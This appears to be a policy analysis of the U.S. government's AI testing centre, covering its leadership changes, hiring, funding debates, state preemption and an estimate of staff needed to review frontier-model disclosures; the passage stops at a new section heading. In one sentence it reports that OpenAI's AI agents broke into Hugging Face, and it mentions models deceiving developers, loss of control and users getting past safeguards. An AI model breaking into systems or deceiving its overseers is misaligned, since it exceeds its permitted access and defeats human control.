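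Fall was a scientist and longtime government administrator. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. MeriTalk reported that he had spent nearly four years before his appointment at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. The Commerce Department's spokesman said he would bring "the scientific leadership needed" to keep America ahead in evaluating frontier models.

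On 20 July, the department confirmed that Fall was resigning. It gave no public reason, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, Quartz (2026) reported. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. When the department announced in April that Fall would "serve as the next Director", it did not say the appointment was temporary. The public statements do not show whether the department had planned a short appointment from the start without saying so, or whether the official was trying to make an awkward exit look better.

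Some later accounts describe Fall's departure as another firing. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter about the center on 13 August. Early in the letter, Khanna (2026) wrote that Fall had resigned, but in a later question he referred to public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The Transformer article in his footnote reports Burns's removal but refers to Fall as the center's current lead, so it does not support the claim that Fall was forced out.

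Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director when Fall left. He had become director of NIST itself on 30 June, less than three weeks earlier. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Khanna called the delay dangerous and asked for answers by 1 September. On 8 November, sixteen weeks after Fall's resignation, the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader.

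Raman can sign documents and defend a budget, but he also runs an agency with thousands of employees, and the center competes with the agency's other programs for his time. Since the autumn, the center has also had to deal informally with a White House office. A company negotiating a testing agreement over this period could have dealt with three heads of the center, or four if the talks had begun under Kelly.

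### Recruiting for six teams

The center started to recruit again before any of this happened. On 19 December 2025 it published a call for experts, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofit groups. It was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists, and structural biologists. It needed them to carry out the seventeen tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had given it in July 2025.

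NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, created in February 2026, describes six teams. The center advertised jobs on all six, mostly through USAJOBS, the government's job site. Fresh Gov Jobs, which collects federal vacancies, listed the Frontier Assessment post as open from 3 to 23 February 2026.

| Team | Main work | Advertised post |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacks on AI agents, such as hijacking and data poisoning | Research engineers and scientists |
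| Applied Systems | How well systems work in real use, and whether tests measure what they should | AI research scientist |
| Chem/Bio | What models can do in chemistry and biology | Evaluator of biological AI models |
| Cyber | How well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software | Specialist in real attackers' methods |
| Frontier Assessment | Overall abilities of American and foreign models | Member of technical staff |
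| Partnerships | Agreements with developers, guidelines and standards | Computer scientist |

The list of teams would suit a much larger office. Based on comparable organizations, IFP assumes that a testing body has one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. If the center has 30 people and follows that pattern, 26 or 27 of them work on the six teams, or four or five per team. A Chem/Bio team of that size would build and run the tests for every company with an agreement, share findings with other agencies, and help write guidance on testing methods. If one person resigned, the team would lose about a fifth of its staff.

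NIST filled these posts through a faster hiring procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. For the more senior version of the biology post, USAJOBS listed having written a widely used benchmark or model as an example of the required skill.

New staff still have little job security, like their predecessors in 2025. Under the biology notice, NIST may require a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". NIST may consider its own needs and the efficiency of the federal service as well as the person's work. Under the older practice, federal employees who reached the end of probation normally stayed unless their agency acted to remove them, whereas now even a good employee can lose the job if the agency takes no action. Anyone who started on these terms in mid-2026 would need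 a certificate by mid-2027.

The notices do not show how many people the center hired. NIST reserved the right to hire several people through the biology notice, but it could also have hired none. On 16 June 2026, NIST posted a staff page for Jodi Casabianca, a research scientist on the Applied Systems team (NIST's *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026)). She may have filled a post of that kind that the center had advertised until 29 December. If she did, and the page went up soon after she arrived, hiring took more than five months from the closing date. At that speed, hiring would take most of the six months that a spring appropriation would leave.

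Guest researchers help with part of this problem because their hosts do not have to create federal jobs for them. The Applied Systems team accepts them through the National Academies' Research Associateship Program, which takes applications in February and August. The careers page does not mention the program for any of the other five teams. Guests can strengthen research on testing methods, but a team that handles unreleased models from competing companies has more reason to rely on its own employees.

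By 30 September 2026, when NIST last updated the careers page, none of the six teams was hiring. NIST gave no reason on the page. The update came a day after Trump's order on the term "super intelligence", which the page now uses throughout, so NIST may have made it to change the wording, and the center may have stopped recruiting earlier. The update also fell on the last day of FY2026, when the period the loan was supposed to cover ended. The 34 requested positions, which still await a full-year budget, would roughly double the center's staff.

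## Four views on whether the center is too small

Hardly anyone defends the center's present budget. The administration has requested nearly three times as much, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, FedScoop reported. People disagree about how much the center has to grow and what authority Congress should take from the states in the meantime. Obernolte and Trahan want both a much better-funded center and a law that covers few companies, while Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants more money for the center and is fighting preemption.

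On 23 July 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a successor to the June discussion draft. The House referred it to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Most of the public statements below date from June and concern the draft.

### Several times the budget

Obernolte has named the largest sum, $100 million a year, which he justifies by the center's many responsibilities. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the text of the June draft, lists 27 duties for the center's director. One is to license private auditors, review their findings and discipline any who fall short. Others include evaluating American and foreign AI systems, developing tools to detect synthetic images and text, examining weak points in the semiconductor supply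 chain, and working with the Labor Department to list high-priority occupations for AI training. A separate section would have the director review every incident report developers file.

With about 30 people, the center could assign roughly one person to each duty. The Institute for Progress estimates that each employee costs $454,000, so the $20 million in H.R. 9363 would pay for about 44 people, and $100 million would pay for about 220.

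The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan also supports $100 million. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) calls that "an order of magnitude" more than the center's current $15 million appropriation, but it is less than seven times as much, and Congress appropriated only up to $10 million. The $15 million figure probably includes a year's share of the center's technology loan.

By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. The center tests OpenAI's models, so at least one developer wants the office that tests it to be stronger. OpenAI may also have a commercial reason, since one capable federal office would probably be easier to deal with than several state ones.

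ARI has asked for more money without naming a figure. When the House passed the FY2026 funding bill, MacKenzie welcomed a major increase for NIST, from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, in a statement for ARI titled *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. Almost all of that increase was earmarked, so the group had won much less than its statement suggested.

J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, asked for staff but did not name a dollar amount. Branch said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that without federal workers to enforce the draft's requirements, "it's just words on paper."

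The weakness of this position is the $100 million figure. Obernolte has admitted that nobody yet knows the right number, and he proposed the same amount with and without mandatory disclosures, so he probably meant it as a rough estimate. The draft would also let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers, so its total budget could be higher than the authorized amount.

### A small office, with others doing the checking

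Neither the White House nor the bills' sponsors have argued that $10 million is enough. People with different goals have each made part of the case for a small center, and the combined case is stronger than any one of them has made.

On this view, the center would have only a few companies to oversee. The June draft's main duties would fall only on developers that pass its revenue threshold and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only very large training runs use. The FRONTIER Act ties coverage to spending on AI research and development. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of its sponsors, said it would focus "only on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Representative Scott Peters, a California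 Democrat, called it "a targeted bill" in a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. A small staff could get to know a handful of companies well, and the center already has testing agreements with five developers.

Many of the disclosures would also be public. Under the House of Representatives draft, large developers would have to post their frontier AI frameworks on their own websites, and every covered developer would have to post a report with each new model. Academics, rival companies, journalists and state officials could read these documents as soon as the center's staff could, and some would have more time to study them. But developers could make any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports would be confidential, and auditors' reports would be exempt from public records requests. Outside readers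 could therefore expose a weak framework much more easily than they could find out whether a model had failed a safety test.

The draft's sponsors rely on private auditors, called independent verification organizations, which the center would license and developers would have to hire. Trahan's office describes them as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to use the same technology as the companies they audit. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, opposes the draft's preemption but supports its audits. If the auditors did the close reading and testing, the center would only have to supervise them. How much work that would save the center depends on how strictly it licenses auditors.

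The White House prefers a voluntary arrangement. Trump's call for self-policing led to an Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers, and the White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organization, a body through which companies set and enforce their own rules. If that body set the safety and security standards and checked compliance, the center could limit itself to measurement, but the companies would be checking one another.

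Others object to a demanding federal regime of any size. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. His objection conflicts with the case for a small center, which depends on private auditors to do the work that government staff would not. If Congress dropped the audits to satisfy NetChoice and kept the center small, the public would have to rely mostly on what companies choose to publish about themselves.

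### Powers, people and independence

A larger budget would not give the center any new legal powers. The June draft would also bar federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity using information that a company gave the center about it in the course of the center's listed duties. This might encourage companies to share more, but a test could then reveal a serious danger without giving any official a basis for acting on it, whatever the center's budget.

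A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that agencies need "genuine visibility" into what laboratories are about to build, and that every delay in building institutions makes the problem more expensive to solve. The FRONTIER Act would give the government stronger powers than the June draft. According to a summary by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the government could issue an emergency order restricting a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that violated an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

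The government would need to gather strong evidence quickly to win such a hearing. It would need people who had tested the model or could read someone else's tests critically. So greater legal power would increase the need for technical staff and for the budget to pay them.

The center's shortage of experts has causes other than its budget. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, described technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up". Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary published in October, calls for rebuilding the government's expertise now as part of any collective action on AI. The June draft addresses recruitment partly by changing the law. It would remove a limit of 15 on the experts NIST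 can hire under special rules, and allow the Commerce Department to pay the center's specialists up to the vice president's salary. If Congress raised the budget but kept the ordinary pay scale, the center could advertise more jobs but not offer higher pay.

Other critics worry about the center's independence, and some fear that its findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others argued that a closer connection to Trump could bring the center prominence and perhaps more funding. If both sides are right, the same arrangement could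 bring the center more money and make it less independent.

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* puts the most emphasis on independence, arguing that AI laws that depend on the executive's cooperation will always be more brittle than oversight spread among independent bodies. Its example is Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded in the first week of his second term. The June draft would reduce that risk by writing the center into law, but the commerce secretary would still appoint its director. Growing from 30 to 220 staff would not stop a secretary who wanted less critical reports from replacing the director.

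People who stress these limits usually want more money as well. The Center for a New American Security added an appendix on the NIST center's funding to its report. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* calls for both modern legal frameworks and stronger government capacity. They disagree with Obernolte about whether $100 million would accomplish much if Congress provided it before fixing the other limits.

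### State laws and the calendar

Opponents of preemption come from both parties. Carson, ARI's president, called it a "generational mistake" and argued that state lawmakers had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, Roll Call reported. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state legislation. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". The heads of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft "a hard no".

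The dispute predates the draft. In May 2025, when House Republicans put a ban on state AI regulation into a tax bill, California state senator Scott Wiener wrote that Congress was capable of "failing to act while also banning states from acting". Fortune (2025) also quoted Alan Wilson, South Carolina's Republican attorney general, as saying that Congress wanted to tie the states' hands instead of offering real solutions. Dozens of attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the ban.

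Many of these people would oppose preemption however large the center was. Steinhauser's objection is more about capacity. He told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and the federal protection in the June draft would depend heavily on an office that does not yet have the staff to provide it. The argument for waiting depends on which of the draft's provisions would take effect first.

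Preemption would come first, because the House of Representatives draft gives no starting date for its ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The ban would therefore apply from the day the president signed the bill. States could not pass, keep or enforce such laws, even ones that resemble the new federal standard. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override a recent Illinois law on the largest AI models, but Trahan's office lists that law, SB 315, among those the draft would "federalize".

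Federal duties would start later. The table shows the latest dates that the draft would allow if it became law on 1 January 2027.

| Latest date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | State laws on AI model development lose their force; Congress permits spending of $100 million a year on the center but provides none |
| 2 March 2027 | The Commerce Department formally establishes the center |
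| 2 June 2027 | The secretary appoints a director |
| 30 June 2027 | The center opens confidential channels for reports on incidents and catastrophic risk |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers publish frameworks and hire licensed auditors |
| 1 January 2030 | Preemption, disclosure duties, audits and the center's mandate all end |

The draft's requirement to publish a report with each new model would take effect without delay. But these reports would include risk assessments made under the developer's framework, and for the first year no federal law would require a framework. So for up to one of the three years, developers could be free of state rules on frameworks and audits before the federal ones applied. A careful company would probably keep its existing framework, but no government could penalize a company that dropped its framework.

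The money might come even later, because the $100 million is only an authorization. Appropriators could add funds to the unfinished FY2027 spending law or wait until FY2028. That year may open with another stopgap, which would probably keep the center from starting to license auditors. The center could spend fees without waiting for appropriators, but it would first have to propose a fee rule, take public comments and issue a final version. Its current staff would have to do that while also writing the rules for auditors. If the center had not licensed any auditors by the end of the first year, developers could not legally hire one.

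The section that would establish the center expires three years after enactment. The Commerce Department could probably keep the office open by administrative decision, as it does today, but without the mandate or the special hiring authority. A specialist who joined in mid-2027 would have about two and a half years of work under the law. That makes it harder to recruit people, especially those who would have to leave a secure post at a laboratory or university.

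The sponsors have answers to much of this. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the three-year limit on preemption as a way to make Congress revisit the subject. States would regain their authority when the center's mandate ended, and their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and product liability would still apply during the preemption. Trahan's office also says state attorneys general could receive the confidential reports and bring cases, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

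State enforcement protects against a federal government that refuses to enforce the law, but it would help less in the first year. State attorneys general could receive the reports only under regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for writing them. The U.S. attorney general could also halt a state case by filing a federal one over the same violations. More importantly, a state that joined the system would be enforcing the same federal duties, most of which would not yet have taken effect.

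Supporters of a national standard also object to leaving the states in charge. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes their view that consistent standards would support innovation and reduce fragmentation. Obernolte and Trahan argued for "a clear national framework" in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Delaying preemption would prolong the patchwork of state laws, but supporters would still get a single standard in the end. Congress could start preemption once the center had received its first full-year appropriation and licensed its first auditors. The June draft has no such provision.

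The FRONTIER Act may reduce the problem. According to the summary by Trahan's office, it would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. If "new" leaves current state laws in force, those laws could cover part of the gap while the center hires staff. States would still lose the power to respond to dangers their existing laws missed.

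### Where the disagreement lies

Franklin considers how many companies the center would oversee, and Obernolte considers how many responsibilities it would have. Both can be right, because a handful of companies can release many models in a year, each with its own report and possibly its own incidents. Their dispute is partly about how many documents the center would receive and how long a competent person would need to judge each one.

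It also matters who that person works for. Someone who trusts licensed auditors or an industry body can accept a modest center that supervises them. Branch wants federal workers to do the enforcement. A center that repeated an auditor's tests to check the results would need its own computing power and experts. NetChoice's objection makes the choice harder, because removing the auditors would leave more for the center to do.

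More money would help the center hire specialists if low pay is keeping them away. It would help less if they are put off by turnover among directors, weak job protection and a mandate that may expire after three years. The center's independence depends more on who can dismiss the director, who sees the findings first and whether the center may publish them than on money.

The cost of a capable center is the least settled point, as Obernolte has admitted, and it also matters to opponents of preemption. If the center costs about $30 million a year, close to what the administration has requested, Congress could plausibly fund it before preempting state laws. If it costs several hundred million, waiting for federal capacity could in practice mean keeping state laws permanently.

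## How much work the disclosures would create

Checking that every document the FRONTIER Act requires has arrived complete would take less than one employee's full time. Judging whether the documents are adequate would take about 3 to 13 full-time employees. Testing the models as well, to see whether the documents are true, would raise that to about 10 to 57. The center has about 30 people. These are estimates, and most of the spread comes from how many models companies release and how long a test takes.

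In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act with others, was pushing for a committee markup in September. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he also wanted new language on containing models, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The bill was still in committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

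The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the reporting and licensing duties to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and does not mention the center or authorize money for the new office. The June draft gives the duties to the center's director and authorizes $100 million a year. NIST's director normally holds an under secretary's title too, so the new official would have equal rank and be outside NIST's chain of command. The commerce secretary could move the center to the new office, leave it in NIST and have it do the work by agreement, or build a second staff. Since the center is the department's testing office, its employees would probably do much of the work in any case, and the estimates assume that they would do all of it.

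### Which companies would have to report

Both bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Its developer's obligations then depend on financial criteria.

| Tier | FRONTIER Act | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a frontier model | The same, plus more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
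| Large frontier developer | In the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| Very large frontier developer | In the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | No such tier |

Both bills count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a laboratory inside a large corporation cannot avoid the revenue test by having few sales of its own. But the FRONTIER Act has a gap, because a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that had raised and spent billions but sold almost nothing would not need a framework or an audit. It would still have to report safety incidents, and to publish a report if it released a model to outsiders.

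The computing threshold could also cover more companies than the sponsors expect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that a developer applies "to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, a small company that downloaded another firm's frontier model and fine-tuned it would become a frontier developer. The under secretary could raise all the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, and would have to consider raising them at least every two years.

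Companies seldom publish how much computing power a training run used, so any count of covered developers is partly a guess. The low count of four comes from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies the June draft's audits would cover. The middle count of six adds Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the center, and Meta. The high count of twelve adds Amazon and Nvidia and leaves four places for foreign companies and startups. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include Chinese developers whose models Americans use, although collecting a fine from one would be difficult.

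Releases are harder to count, because a new version of an existing model may not need its own report. The bill requires one for a "substantial modification", such as a new feature that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk, and the under secretary would have 180 days to write the criteria. NIST dates Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model to 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 to 14 August, 59 days later, which is a pace of about six releases a year. Z.ai's models may fall below the computing threshold, but its larger competitors have at least as much reason to update often. The low case uses three reportable releases a year for each developer, and the other two use six.

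| Estimate for a year like 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Of these, large or very large | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Of these, very large | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Reportable model releases | 12 | 36 | 72 |

Franklin's "handful of companies", the phrase Ripon Advance quoted, fits the low and middle counts well. But six companies could still produce 36 releases.

### What would arrive, and what someone would have to read

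The FRONTIER Act would create ten kinds of document. Federal officials would have to review only two of them.

| Document | Who owes it and when | Must officials review it? | In the June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers; public; they review it yearly and justify major changes within 30 days | No | The same |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with each new or substantially changed model; public | No | The same |
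| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers, within 72 hours; confidential | Yes | Within 15 days; review required |
| Summary of risks from internal use of models | Large developers, normally every three months; confidential | Yes | Confidential risk reports with no schedule; review required |
| Compliance audit | Large developers, yearly; redacted copy to officials | No | Part of the twice-yearly audit |
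| Registration statement | Large developers, yearly, with a fee | No, but they must publish a list of filers | None |
| Licensed auditor's assessment | Very large developers, at least every six months | No | Large developers, every six months; review required |
| Developer's follow-up to the assessment | Very large developers, within 30 days | No | Large developers, within 30 days |
| Auditor's supplemental report | Within seven days of finding that an earlier assessment no longer holds | No | The same, for large developers |
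| Incident report from the public | Anyone, at any time | No | The same |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that released nothing and had no incidents would still owe eleven documents a year: a framework, an audit, a registration statement, four risk summaries, two assessments and two follow-ups. Under the June draft from the House of Representatives, a large developer would owe five on a fixed schedule. The FRONTIER Act creates more paperwork per company but requires less of it to be read. The June draft lists "receiving and reviewing" audit results among the director's duties, and the later bill has no equivalent line.

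Neither bill defines "review" or sets a deadline for it. A developer would have 72 hours to report that someone had stolen its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but officials could legally take months to read the report.

The definition of "incident" affects the workload more than the review rule does. The June draft includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Users regularly find prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and each discovery could count. If the center's own testers got past them, that could count too, and the developer would have to report it to the center. The FRONTIER Act drops that item. It covers theft of model weights or tampering with them, loss of control, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk. It excludes deception during a test meant to provoke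 it but has no such exception for loss of control, so an agent that broke out of a test and onto the internet would probably count.

One change in the FRONTIER Act would give officials more to read. The June draft lets a developer redact its public reports and only requires it to keep the redacted text for five years. The later bill also requires the developer to send officials the unredacted version. Outside researchers could still check the public part, but only the government would routinely see the text redacted from a framework or a model's risk assessment.

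### Three levels of oversight

A filing check means confirming that a document exists and has every part the law requires. A substantive review means judging whether the document's claims are adequate. Verification by testing means testing the model to find out whether the claims are true.

Suppose a developer writes in a transparency report that its new model gives no meaningful help with making nerve agents. An employee doing a filing check would confirm that the report includes the risk assessments, their results and the model's release date. A chemist doing a substantive review would ask whether the test questions were hard enough and whether the testers used a version of the model without safeguards. Even if the chemist found the testing poor, the developer's claim could still be true, and staff would have to test the model themselves to find out.

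An office could probably satisfy the FRONTIER Act's review duty by reading each incident report once and filing it. Some other provisions would have little effect if the office did no more than that. The bill bans knowingly false statements in transparency reports, but nobody is likely to catch a false statement about a model's abilities without testing the model or seeing the developer's internal results. Officials would also have to revoke an auditor's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, and they would need an independent way to find that out.

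The FRONTIER Act gives the government no right to test a model before release. Auditors would get access to a very large developer's systems, and officials could demand the auditors' unredacted reports and supporting materials. To run its own tests, the center would still need a voluntary agreement or would have to use the model's public version with its safeguards on.

### The calculation

The work at each level comes from one formula:

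items per year × hours per item ÷ productive hours per employee = person-years

A federal employee is paid for about 2,080 hours a year. After leave, holidays, training and meetings, perhaps 1,600 remain for the work itself. The 1,600 figure and all the hours for documents and tests are assumptions.

In this estimate, a filing check takes four hours per document, enough to read it for completeness, log it and write to the company if something is missing. A substantive review of a framework takes 160 hours, or two specialists for two weeks. A transparency report takes 120 hours, because experts in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning would each need about a week with it. An auditor's assessment also takes 120 hours. An incident report takes two people a week, and most other documents take one person a week. Registration statements need only a filing check at any level of review.

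| Document | Hours per review | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 160 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Transparency reports | 120 | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| Incident reports | 80 | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Internal-use risk summaries | 40 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Compliance audits | 40 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Registration statements | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Auditors' assessments | 120 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Follow-ups to assessments | 40 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
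| Supplemental reports | 40 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Total documents | | 64 | 126 | 262 |
| Total review hours | | 4,656 | 10,104 | 21,240 |

Most of the document counts follow from the bill's schedule and the number of developers, but the numbers of incident and supplemental reports have to be estimated. The three cases assume one, three and six incidents a year per developer, and one, one and two supplemental reports per very large developer. The totals leave out duplicate copies, developers' replies to supplemental reports, and anything members of the public send in.

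Verification by testing would add an estimated 960 hours per model release, or four people working for six weeks. The tests would cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the hijacking of agents and the strength of the safeguards. In the low case, testing 12 releases would take 7.2 person-years (12 × 960 hours ÷ 1,600 hours per person-year), on top of 2.9 person-years for reviewing the documents.

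| Person-years per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing check | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Substantive review | 2.9 | 6.3 | 13.3 |
| Verification by testing, including substantive review | 10.1 | 27.9 | 56.5 |

The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review only the incident reports and the internal-use summaries. A substantive review of those documents would take 0.6 person-years in the low case, 1.5 in the middle case and 4.6 in the high case. Even in the high case, the center could meet the bill's explicit duties with its present staff, without anyone in the government reading a framework.

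The figures cover specialists' time only. They exclude managers, lawyers and the people who would run the secure system for confidential reports.

### The two assumptions that matter most

In the middle case, doubling the time for every document review would add about 6 person-years, while doubling the time for every test would add almost 22. If each employee had 1,400 productive hours a year instead of 1,600, all the totals would rise by only a seventh. The necessary size of a testing office therefore depends mostly on the number of releases and the length of a test. The following figures are for testing alone, in person-years.

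| Length of a test | 12 releases | 36 releases | 72 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 hours (four people for three weeks) | 3.6 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| 960 hours (four people for six weeks) | 7.2 | 21.6 | 43.2 |
| 1,920 hours (eight people for six weeks) | 14.4 | 43.2 | 86.4 |

There are good reasons to expect shorter tests. A company that adds one feature to a model may not need a full new round, and the center's automated search for attacks already does work that people would otherwise do by hand. As the center builds reusable tests, a developer's second model should take less time to test than its first. If these assumptions hold, it would be reasonable to plan for 480 hours.

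But some of the most informative tests are slow. To measure uplift directly, researchers have to recruit people, give some of them the model and others ordinary tools, and compare how well they do. A single study like this could use up the 960 hours. Tests also have to get harder as models improve, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. The shortest length in the table is probably realistic only for minor updates.

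Even with enough staff, the center's results might come late, because a developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. If the center started that day and took six weeks, and the developer released a model every 59 days, as Z.ai did, the center would finish about 17 days before the next release. Early access under a voluntary agreement would solve this, but a developer can end such an agreement.

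The annual totals also don't show when the work would arrive. Every large developer's first framework, compliance audit and registration statement would be due one year after the bill became law. In the middle case, those 18 documents would take about 1,200 hours to review, or three quarters of a person-year, and would all arrive within a few days unless some companies filed early.

### What the center has managed so far

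NIST's list of the center's announcements includes at least six published evaluations. The oldest is a test that the center and the UK institute ran jointly on a model before its release. The center later assessed several DeepSeek models, and in 2026 it published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, as well as another joint test with the UK institute. Those four evaluations compare with 12 releases in the low case.

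The comparison is unfair to the center, which reports its tests of American models to the developers in confidence. If it had done two confidential evaluations for every published one in 2026, its total would have been 12, the same as the low case. No public information confirms or rules out that ratio. The published evaluations are also a poor sample, since four of the six cover Chinese models, which the center could test without anyone's permission.

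There is little on record about how long a test takes. NIST lists the center's assessment of GLM-5.3 before its 24 November draft on uplift, so staff finished the assessment within about 15 weeks of the model's release. That timing is consistent with a six-week test or one twice as long, and it does not show how many people took part.

The center has agreements with five developers, which include all four companies in the low case and five of the six in the middle case. In the high case it would have no agreement with seven of the twelve, some of them foreign companies with little reason to sign.

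Several of the center's other agreements bring in different work. It has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement for USAi, the platform through which agencies use AI models. It also has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. In the autumn it published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents while developers train and test models. These would be useful background for anyone reading incident reports, but the same small staff produced them.

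### The work already on the list

If 26 or 27 of the center's people are technical, as its estimated size suggests, the middle case for testing would require slightly more technical staff than the center has. All of them would have to stop evaluating Chinese models, writing guidelines and answering requests from other agencies. If half of them could move to the new work, those roughly 13 people would be enough for the low case for testing and nearly enough for a substantive review in the high case.

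The June draft would make it hard to free up half the staff. Besides the auditing system, the center's duties would include studying how foreign competitors adopt AI, preparing a toolkit for cybersecurity incidents, setting best practices for scientific training data, and meeting twice a year with agencies and companies. Each year the director would also have to report to Congress on subjects as far from model testing as energy generation and semiconductor supply chains, and recommend updates to the law's definitions after consulting academics, companies and open-source developers. Much of this is writing and coordination, which policy analysts would do better than chemists or security engineers, so the center would need more staff and a different mix of skills.

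The FRONTIER Act has a shorter list but would create a heavier workload in the first six months. Within 180 days, the under secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for licensing auditors, and criteria for deciding which changes to a model or framework count as significant. For each, officials would have to publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them. They would also have to open two confidential reporting channels by the same date. If each set of rules took four people full time for half a year, that would be six person-years of work before the first framework was due, and the bill authorizes no money for it.

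Some of the later work would come without warning. If an official complained that a company had blacked out too much of an auditor's assessment, the under secretary would have 30 days to decide. An emergency order against a model would take much more work. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order quickly, but it would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could demand a hearing, and the secretary would have to reach a decision within 30 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

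To keep an order in force for a year, the secretary would have to make four such findings. If the department had published methods for assessing the risk, the secretary would have to attach a technical assessment using them to each one. At 960 hours each, the four assessments would take 2.4 person-years of work from the same cyber or biology specialists who were supposed to be testing new models at the time.

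## Whether auditors, other agencies and fees could fill the gap

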